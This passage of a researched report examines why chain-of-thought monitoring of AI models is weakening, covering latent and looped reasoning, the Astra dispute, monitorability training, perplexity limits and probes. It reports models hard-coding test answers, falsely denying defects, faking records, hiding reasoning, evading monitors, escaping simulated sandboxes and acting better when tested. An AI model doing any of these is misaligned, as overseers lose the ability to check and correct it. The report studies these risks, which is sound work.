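| 500 | +12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

Astra wrote no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 samples. Accuracy rose steadily as more filler numbers were added, up to 500, so the benefit probably comes from the extra tokens and not from the sentence about filler in the prompt. Filler improved Astra's score on graduate-level science questions by up to about 4 points, but ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points on a small set of questions about scheming.

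Filler, like the strings of dots in the New York University experiment, lets a model do more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. The researchers in the Astra experiment supplied the filler themselves and didn't test whether a model can make the same use of text it writes, such as a restatement of the question. If it can, its chain of thought could support calculations that don't appear in the text.

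### Better prediction, less need to write

Much of the growth in no-CoT capability seems to come from pretraining. Developers measure how well a model has learned to predict ordinary text by its perplexity:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its perplexity on them is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

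In a November 2026 study, Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT). Some architecture changes also helped. They used this no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as proxies for monitorability, though they call both imperfect. Because scaling improves no-CoT capability and later training can improve CoT controllability, they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

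The link with perplexity plausibly arises because ordinary text often gives results without the working, though this is an inference. To predict "391" after "17 × 23 =", a model has to multiply within a single pass or remember the answer. The same is true when a page states a diagnosis, a chess move or the answer to an exercise without the reasoning behind it. A model that gets better at predicting such text gets better at producing answers without writing down the steps.

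draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also argues that improvements in perplexity reliably raise no-CoT capability, and that changes in architecture can raise it further. If that is right, developers don't have to do anything unusual for written reasoning to become less necessary. Lower perplexity is what they have always wanted from pretraining.

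This matters for oversight because, as Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*, a chain of thought lets OpenAI monitor the ability that a model gains from reasoning in writing, but not what it can already do without writing. Written reasoning could make a difference on the problems that a model fails when it has to answer at once. On the competition problems above, GPT-5.5 failed 61% under that condition and Astra failed 23%.

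The essay gives two other reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they also mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, as 凤凰网 also reports. According to Taylor and colleagues, the AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

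### Passing on vectors instead of words

Everything so far concerns models that have to write a token whenever they want to carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Some researchers have removed that requirement. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes one of the first such models, Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues built at Meta in 2024. The name stands for "chain of continuous thought". It works like this:

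1. The model reads the question in the usual way, and its top layer produces a vector for the last position.
2. With an ordinary model, the software would now use this vector to choose a token. Coconut skips this step.
3. The software feeds the vector itself into the bottom layer, as if it were the next token.
4. The model runs another pass, which produces another vector, and the process repeats a limited number of times.
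5. The software then switches back to ordinary tokens, and the model writes its answer.

A vector can carry far more information than a token. Coconut is based on GPT-2, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most about 16 bits. The version Hao's team used has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, each vector holds 12,288 bits, almost 800 times as much. The model can't use all this capacity, but it can represent several possibilities at once, whereas writing a token would commit it to one.

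The researchers compared Coconut with a GPT-2 that they had trained to write a chain of thought:

| Test | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy of Coconut | Tokens Coconut used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 98.8% | 98.8% | about a tenth as many |
| Choosing from a large set of options | 77.5% | 97% | about a third as many |
| Elementary mathematics | 43% | 34% | about a third as many |

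Coconut did worst on the task closest to what people use reasoning models for. Hao suspected that it would have done better if the team had trained the model to use latent reasoning from the start. The model has only 124 million weights, so the experiment can't show whether the method would work in one thousands of times larger. Hao doubted that leading companies would adopt latent reasoning soon, because they would have to rebuild much of what they had already invested in.

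The full-bandwidth transformer, a newer design that Raschka describes from an August 2026 paper, still writes out text, but it combines each new token with the top-layer vector from the previous pass and feeds both into the next pass. In a model with a billion weights, this shortened the written reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without making the answers worse. The reasoning was no longer shorter once the researchers had also trained the model to follow instructions. They didn't check whether an ordinary model with more layers would have shortened its reasoning too.

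The combination could mislead an overseer more than Coconut does. The model still writes a chain of thought, so a log of its work looks normal. But the text is no longer its only way to carry results from one pass to the next, so the serial-depth argument no longer shows that any of the reasoning must be in the text.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer lets a model do more computation on each token before it writes the next one. Raschka uses Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example, a model with 3 billion weights that anyone can download. A token's vector goes through all 22 of the model's layers, then through the same layers again, before the model chooses the next token.

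The model therefore applies 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22. This saves memory, but each token still takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 44 layers. The model also has to store separate intermediate results for each pass. When Nanbeige's developers made the two passes share them, the model got worse. A third pass brought small gains but slowed training and made it less stable.

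ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, with 2.6 billion weights, goes through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Other designs let the number of passes vary. One of these is the recurrent-depth model that Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland trained, which has 3.5 billion weights and eight layers. A vector goes through the first two layers once, through the middle four as often as needed, and through the last two once:

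layers applied = 2 + 4 × loops + 2

With 25 loops, that makes 104. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would later work with different amounts of calculation. Whoever runs the model can set a limit of, say, 8, 32 or 64 loops, and the software can stop early when another loop barely changes the model's prediction of the next token.

The model solved about 28% of a set of elementary mathematics problems. OLMo-7B, an older model with twice as many weights and more training, solved about 4%. Both scores are poor by current standards. Extra loops helped on mathematics and programming, but on a test of everyday common sense they brought little further benefit after about eight loops. Raschka also describes a 2025 experiment in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step mathematics problems. So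 looping seems to help most with the work that a model would otherwise do in its chain of thought.

Estimates of how much looping saves vary widely. The Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports savings of 50% to 90% in computing power for the same performance. SMELT, a September 2026 study described by Raschka, made a stricter comparison between looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, the same number of weights and the same memory for stored results. In models with up to 54 billion weights, looping cut the computing needed for training by about 7% to 18%. Developers would still want that saving, but it gives them much less reason to adopt looping than a 90% saving would.

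### How much text each design still needs

A looped model can still write a chain of thought. Kahn describes the final answer as the only text that such a model produces, but the looping in Raschka's examples happens within each token, and the model then writes that token as usual. The difference is in how much it can do between tokens:

longest sequence of steps per token = layers × loops

An ordinary model with 50 layers has to write at least 199 tokens to solve a problem with 10,000 steps in sequence. Other designs lower this minimum:

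| Design | Steps per token | Minimum text for 10,000 steps | Minimum text for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, used once | 50 | 199 tokens | 1,999 tokens |
| 50 layers, used twice | 100 | 99 tokens | 999 tokens |
| 50 layers, used 25 times | 1,250 | 7 tokens | 79 tokens |
| Vectors passed from token to token | no fixed limit | none | none |

A fixed number of loops divides the minimum amount the model must write by a constant, so a problem ten times as long still requires about ten times as much writing. Passing vectors from token to token removes that minimum for problems of any length, because the model can make any number of passes without turning a vector into a word.

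The difference is less clear in practice, because enough loops would leave almost nothing to read. The number of loops may also change. Goldstein's model applies 36 layers per token with 8 loops and 260 with 64, and its operator can switch between them without retraining it. A monitorability test at 8 loops wouldn't show how the same model behaves at 64.

The minimum reasoning a model has to write down also doesn't predict how much it will write. Models usually write far more than they need to, and a looped model may keep doing so.

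### The dispute over Astra

In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), then at OpenAI, listed a shift to latent reasoning among four threats to monitoring. Less than a year later, many people thought OpenAI had made that shift. At the start of September 2026, about two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source said the technique improved performance but meant that Astra and similar models would show less of their reasoning.

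Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought Astra's looping was probably limited, and worried more that developers would next scale it up until models reason almost entirely in vectors. As one of the Hugging Face investigators, Greenblatt had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had already shown an interest in faking their records, and could have built a much more convincing false account if they had been able to reason at length without writing their reasoning down.

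Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, similarly said that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it would "have the option to massively increase the recurrence". He thought doing so would destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Several other experts told Kahn they were mainly concerned that other companies might copy OpenAI and go further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the computational depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitoring was getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The two sides had more in common than the argument suggested. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and people from Redwood Research helped write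 the 2025 position paper on monitorability with Korbak and Balesni.

The factor of two is reassuring for long tasks because, by the arithmetic above, doubling the depth at most halves the text a model has to write. It is less informative about how much the depth changes from one model to the next, because OpenAI hasn't published the depth of any of them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice the depth of GPT-4, Pachocki's statement would still be true, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Even then, the problem with 10,000 steps would need at least 49 tokens instead of 199.

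OpenAI hasn't confirmed the details of the design. Raschka thinks it very likely that Astra uses some looping, but notes that the factor of two could also describe a model with more ordinary layers. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does use some.

OpenAI confirmed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in its system card for Astra, as quoted by The Stack. It also found that monitoring could sometimes fail when researchers instructed the model to evade it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

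Raschka doesn't think looping is the cause, because more capable models already needed fewer tokens before Astra. Few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable than the wordier Luna. Raschka would be concerned if looped models gave misleading accounts of their reasoning more often than ordinary ones, but sees no strong evidence that they do.

This is a good argument about the cause, but if Astra writes less because it is better at the task, the monitor still has less to read. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that it would be the worst news if greater capability were the only cause, because OpenAI could remove a harmful design feature, but nobody is going to stop making models more capable.

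According to the same post, capability probably does not explain the whole drop. Astra's ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought was well above the trend, and its control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier models' control had fallen. Other possible causes include accidental training pressure on the reasoning, or training data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. Korbak, speaking for OpenAI, said the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct pressure.

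OpenAI's own November study weakens the strongest form of that claim, because it found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki's reply is compatible with this finding, because monitorability could be falling mainly for other reasons, with looping making a small contribution. Outsiders can't measure that contribution without a version of Astra that has the same training but no loops.

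Some critics were less alarmed after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the report "very bad if true" but then welcomed the news that the depth was limited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried by a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but feared that the number of loops would gradually grow large. Korbak thought that the day a leading company trains a fully recurrent model of the largest size would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, but that it had not yet come.

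### Do fast tokens weaken the motive for latent reasoning?

Researchers promote latent reasoning partly because it saves tokens. If tokens become fast and cheap, that saving might matter less, and companies might be more willing to let models keep writing their reasoning down. The studies above don't test this, so what follows is inference from their figures.

Suppose a model writes 9,000 reasoning tokens, as Astra does at max effort, and a latent version needs only a tenth as many steps, as Coconut did in its best result. Each step still takes a full pass through the model, so it lasts about as long as writing a token:

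| Steps per second | 9,000 written tokens | 900 vector steps | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 180 seconds | 18 seconds | 162 seconds |
| 750 | 12 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| 3,400 | 2.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

At 50 tokens per second, latent reasoning would make an answer that takes three minutes arrive almost as quickly as a reply in conversation. At 3,400 tokens per second, it would save only a couple of seconds, and many developers might not think that worth losing the written reasoning.

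Speculative decoding strengthens this argument. With a good drafter, it produces about 3.4 tokens from each pass of the large model. Its usual rule for accepting drafted tokens doesn't work on vectors, because a vector isn't chosen from a list of tokens. In two of its three tests, Coconut, which reasons in vectors, needed about a third as many tokens as the model that wrote out its reasoning. Speculative decoding could make the model that writes out its reasoning about as fast as Coconut while keeping all of its text.

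Latent reasoning could also save money, which gives companies a motive besides shorter waits. If a vector step takes as much compute as a token, the latent model in the example uses 90% less compute, however fast the hardware is. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, its reasoning would cost 4.5 cents per answer instead of 45. For a company that serves a million such answers a day, the difference is worth about $405,000 a day. Faster hardware would weaken this motive only if it also made tokens much cheaper, and at present companies usually charge extra for speed.

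Companies might want latent reasoning even if tokens were free. A vector holds more information than a word, and Coconut had an accuracy advantage on one of its tests. Kahn mentions that latent reasoning may also appeal to companies because competitors can't easily train their own models on reasoning that never becomes text.

Very fast chips could make looping more attractive because it saves on-chip memory, their scarcest resource. A model with 31 gigabytes of weights fills at least 62 of Nvidia's Groq 3 chips, but a looped model of the same depth that stored half as many weights would need only about 31. Looping wouldn't remove the chain of thought, but it would give hardware companies and their customers a reason to prefer designs that do more computation between tokens.

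Faster inference has no obvious effect on how much pretraining improves a model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model with lower perplexity can answer more questions this way whether it generates 50 tokens per second or 3,400. Developers may decide not to replace written reasoning with vectors if tokens are fast to generate, but that speed can't make a model write out steps it no longer needs.

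## What would keep long reasoning open to checking?

Developers could train models to write more informative reasoning, publish measurements of how well monitors can use it, or agree to limit the models they build. They could also rely more on other evidence, such as tests before release and a model's internal vectors. Training has the most direct experimental support so far, but researchers have tried it only on open-weight models, and mostly on short chains of thought.

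### Rewarding informative reasoning

Ordinary training favours whatever reasoning leads to a good answer, whether or not it helps a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that follows.

They use mutual information, which here means how much easier the output is to predict for someone who has read the chain of thought as well as the prompt. For example, reading "I'll hard-code the answers to the three tests" makes the model's program much easier to predict, but a reader learns almost nothing from "I'll write a clean, general solution" if the model writes it before honest and dishonest programs alike.

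The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. The software then calculates how probable each output would be after each of the chains of thought:

reward = log(probability of the output after its own chain of thought ÷ its average probability after all the chains in the group)

The researchers also divide by the length of the output, which the following example leaves out. Suppose a group has four attempts, and one output has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 10%, 5% and 5% after the others. The average is 25%, so the reward is log(80/25), or about 1.16. If all four chains are equally vague and the output has a probability of 25% after each, the reward is log(1), or 0.

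In each group, the most informative quarter of the chains of thought all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the worst ones. The method also limits how much the model can change what it does after a given chain of thought. Otherwise the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "apple" before every hard-coded program. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

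Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors for different reasons:

| What had damaged the reasoning | What the researchers measured | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on length | completeness and clarity, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | share of cheating programs a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
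| Documents describing a monitor | share of false denials a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

In the first case, they had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly about science questions, which lowered its score from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24%. The original loss was small, and rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well here.

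The second model, with 7 billion weights, had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others, without revealing this in its reasoning. The extra training cut cheating from 86% of its programs to 27%. Combined with the monitor's better detection rate, this reduced undetected cheating from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, because it shifted towards honest reasoning it could already produce. When the researchers rewarded length alone, the chains of thought grew just as long, but the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating.

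The third model was another version of gpt-oss-120b, in a customer support role. It had been trained on invented documents to conceal product defects, and told that a monitor was checking its reasoning and that it would be shut down if caught. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 56% of conversations. The extra training reduced this to 25%, still far above the original model's 0.7%.

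The limit on private codes involves a tradeoff. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the remaining cheating in the coding test but wrongly flagged 20% of the honest programs, compared with 4% when the limit was in place.

The method also helped an undamaged model. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the chains of thought became 11% shorter.

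In the coding, customer-support and safety tests, the chains of thought averaged no more than 500 tokens, so it isn't clear that the method would work on chains of 9,000. It would certainly need more computation. With 16 attempts per prompt, the method scores 256 pairings of an output with a chain of thought, and longer chains add to the computation for each pairing. Faster decoding would speed up the attempts but do much less for the scoring, which involves reading existing text. Anwar and colleagues expect the amount of computation to be a particular problem for agents that work in many steps.

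They also don't know whether the gains would survive further training or hold up against a model trying to evade the monitor. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the text may contain the information in a form the monitor can't use.

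### Gains from ordinary training

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor without any special reward. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, on tasks that a program can check. At intervals they measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. The table gives the average change in g-mean², the score that multiplies the monitor's true positive and true negative rates:

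| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the tasks. Instruction-following tasks, where the model must meet stated requirements, helped most. The larger model scored at best 0.54 after training on the other three kinds of task, and a version then trained for 600 steps on instruction following reached 0.64. A developer could add such a stage with fairly little extra training, but a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at hiding something when told to.

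Xiong and colleagues trace the gains mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that the model's answers depended more on its written reasoning. A monitor may therefore get better at noticing a hint while the text remains a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Monitorability also didn't reliably improve with task performance.

Models allowed longer responses during training performed better, but their monitorability improved less. OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI compared lengths in models it had already trained. A company that raises the cap on response length during training because its chips have become ten times faster might lose some of the monitorability it would otherwise gain without extra effort.

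Ordinary training can also make reasoning harder to check, even if developers never score the reasoning itself. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes one way this happens. A model's answer depends on the text before it, so harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers. Training that rewards those answers also reinforces the reasoning that came before them. The paper proposes two changes to training that improved the balance between monitorability and task performance.

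### Publishing the results

In their 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

1. Develop good tests of monitorability and agree on standard ones.
2. Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that companies release with new models.
3. Take the results into account when deciding what to train and release.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. They say a company that releases a model whose design makes its reasoning unreadable should explain the decision in the system card. They also allow that a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a model that behaves much better.

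Companies already do some of this. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. Anwar and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. But OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease, so publishing a result doesn't keep the reasoning readable unless the company, its customers or a regulator acts on it.

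The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. TNW reports that under the code, the results the 2025 paper asked for also go into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A company might give a regulator details that it wouldn't show competitors, but outside researchers would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

draganover wants all leading companies to publish another relationship as well, between how well their models predict text after pretraining and how long a problem they can solve without writing. OpenAI has already done so. If others did the same, outsiders could see whether written reasoning is becoming less necessary across the industry or mainly at one company.

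A published score needs to come with the length of reasoning it applies to. Results for Astra at medium effort, for example, would be little evidence about reasoning ten times as long. Writing ten times faster doesn't change the score unless the method used to speed it up also changes the text.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed setting industry-wide limits based on how well a model predicts. As a first step, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

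The measurements are of log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be about 50%.

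Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. Models that predict text better can usually do more without writing out their reasoning, so the limits would directly address one cause of the decline in monitorability.

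Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) quotes both and urges Google and other companies to publish their figures.

Differences in how models divide text into tokens can distort comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to 104 for each. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their averages per token are 0.80 and 0.52. Dividing by the number of words or characters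 instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, had more basic objections. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply and called this kind of measurement an excellent research tool, but raised three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

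Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (log-perplexity), but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first. thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, so a limit just beyond GPT-4 could have let through most of the reasoning models OpenAI built in that time.

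Kaplan also thinks companies could avoid the limit by making the number look worse without making the model weaker. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

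Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what an overseer wants to know, but it is harder to measure than perplexity. If a model fails to evade a monitor in a test, that may only mean the tester didn't find the right instructions.

Developers measure perplexity on a fixed text without letting the model reason, so the length of a chain of thought and the speed of writing it don't affect the result. A company that had reached the limit could still improve its model's answers by letting it reason for ten times as long, and faster chips would make this more practical. That could help people who want readable reasoning, because more of the model's ability would depend on text. But the harm would outweigh this benefit if the extra reinforcement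 learning taught the model to control or hide what it writes.

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power or mandatory delays before deployment to limits on individual models. He argues that companies could keep improving their algorithms under such limits, and that nobody has a good way to show that exceeding them has become safe.

### Agreements to limit latent reasoning

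Developers could also agree not to build models that do most of their reasoning in vectors. Pachocki made a broader case for restraint in a September essay, published three days after Astra's release. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. According to *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling alone if necessary, but he also calls for international coordination to enforce commitments.

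A rule on latent reasoning would need a definition that inspectors could check. The rule could, for example, cap opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can take in a row without producing anything readable. Such a cap would allow modest looping but rule out designs like Coconut. Anyone can check whether an open-weight model meets the cap, but inspectors would need to see the design of a closed one.

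The cap would still help with longer problems, because the minimum amount of text would grow with the number of steps, regardless of chip speed. But it wouldn't preserve written reasoning on problems that a model learns to solve in fewer steps. According to OpenAI, that kind of improvement explains Astra's decline better than its architecture does.

If one company accepted a cap and others didn't, its competitors would gain the savings from latent reasoning, which depend on the design. In the strict comparison that Raschka describes, looping saved 7% to 18% of the computing needed for training, which a company might give up to keep its models readable. A method that replaced 90% of reasoning tokens would be much harder to give up. An agreement that covered only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to use it. Faster decoding narrows the difference in waiting time but doesn't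 remove the difference in cost.

In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose giving models less room to reason between tokens by training them to stop a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. If a 50-layer model stopped after 25 layers every time, a problem with 10,000 steps would need at least 399 written tokens instead of 199. The real effect would be smaller because difficult tokens would still use all the layers. The researchers expect the method to make reasoning more verbose and easier to monitor. Users would have to wait for the extra tokens, so the method suits fast hardware, as does using a smaller model that reasons for longer.

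### Evidence besides the text

If models write out less of their reasoning, overseers will have to rely more on the models' actions, internal workings and behaviour in tests. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight*, the AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, disagreed about whether watching agents' actions would be enough. In its December follow-up, the institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier models had.

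Another source of evidence is the vectors that a model calculates as it works. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. Researchers find the weights from examples with known outcomes. In the safety tests by Anwar and colleagues, a probe and a text monitor both tried to predict from part of the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%:

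| Test | Text monitor | Probe | Text monitor after monitorability training | Probe after monitorability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 64% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| StrongREJECT | 68% | 74% | 73% | 77% |
| SORRY-Bench | 65% | 69% | 70% | 74% |

The probe did better than the text monitor every time, but it had the advantage of being trained on this specific question. A text monitor can look for many kinds of misbehaviour and can point to the sentence it flagged, which helps a reviewer decide whether the alarm is real. The probe also read vectors from a model that was reasoning in writing, so these results don't show how well it would work on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

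Probes can easily keep up with a fast model because they read vectors the model has already computed. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions to produce each token. Probes would also cope with chains of thought ten times as long, though more checks mean more chances for a false alarm. But only someone with the model's weights can run a probe, so outside evaluators of closed models would again need the developer's permission. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought it would take further breakthroughs to turn research on models' internal workings into reliable tools for overseeing agents.

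Developers can also audit a model before release by putting it in situations where it might misbehave, but these audits can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

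Audits partly depend on written reasoning too. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual, and researchers can sometimes see this in its chain of thought. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. If they also write out less of their reasoning, auditors may no longer be able to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

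Faster inference makes audits quicker. A task of a million tokens takes about five and a half hours at 50 tokens per second and 33 minutes at 500. Cost is a bigger problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, a developer has to run about 3,000 tasks. At Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, 3,000 tasks of a million tokens each would cost $150,000. Tasks ten times as long would cost $1.5 million, even if the model generated tokens ten times faster.
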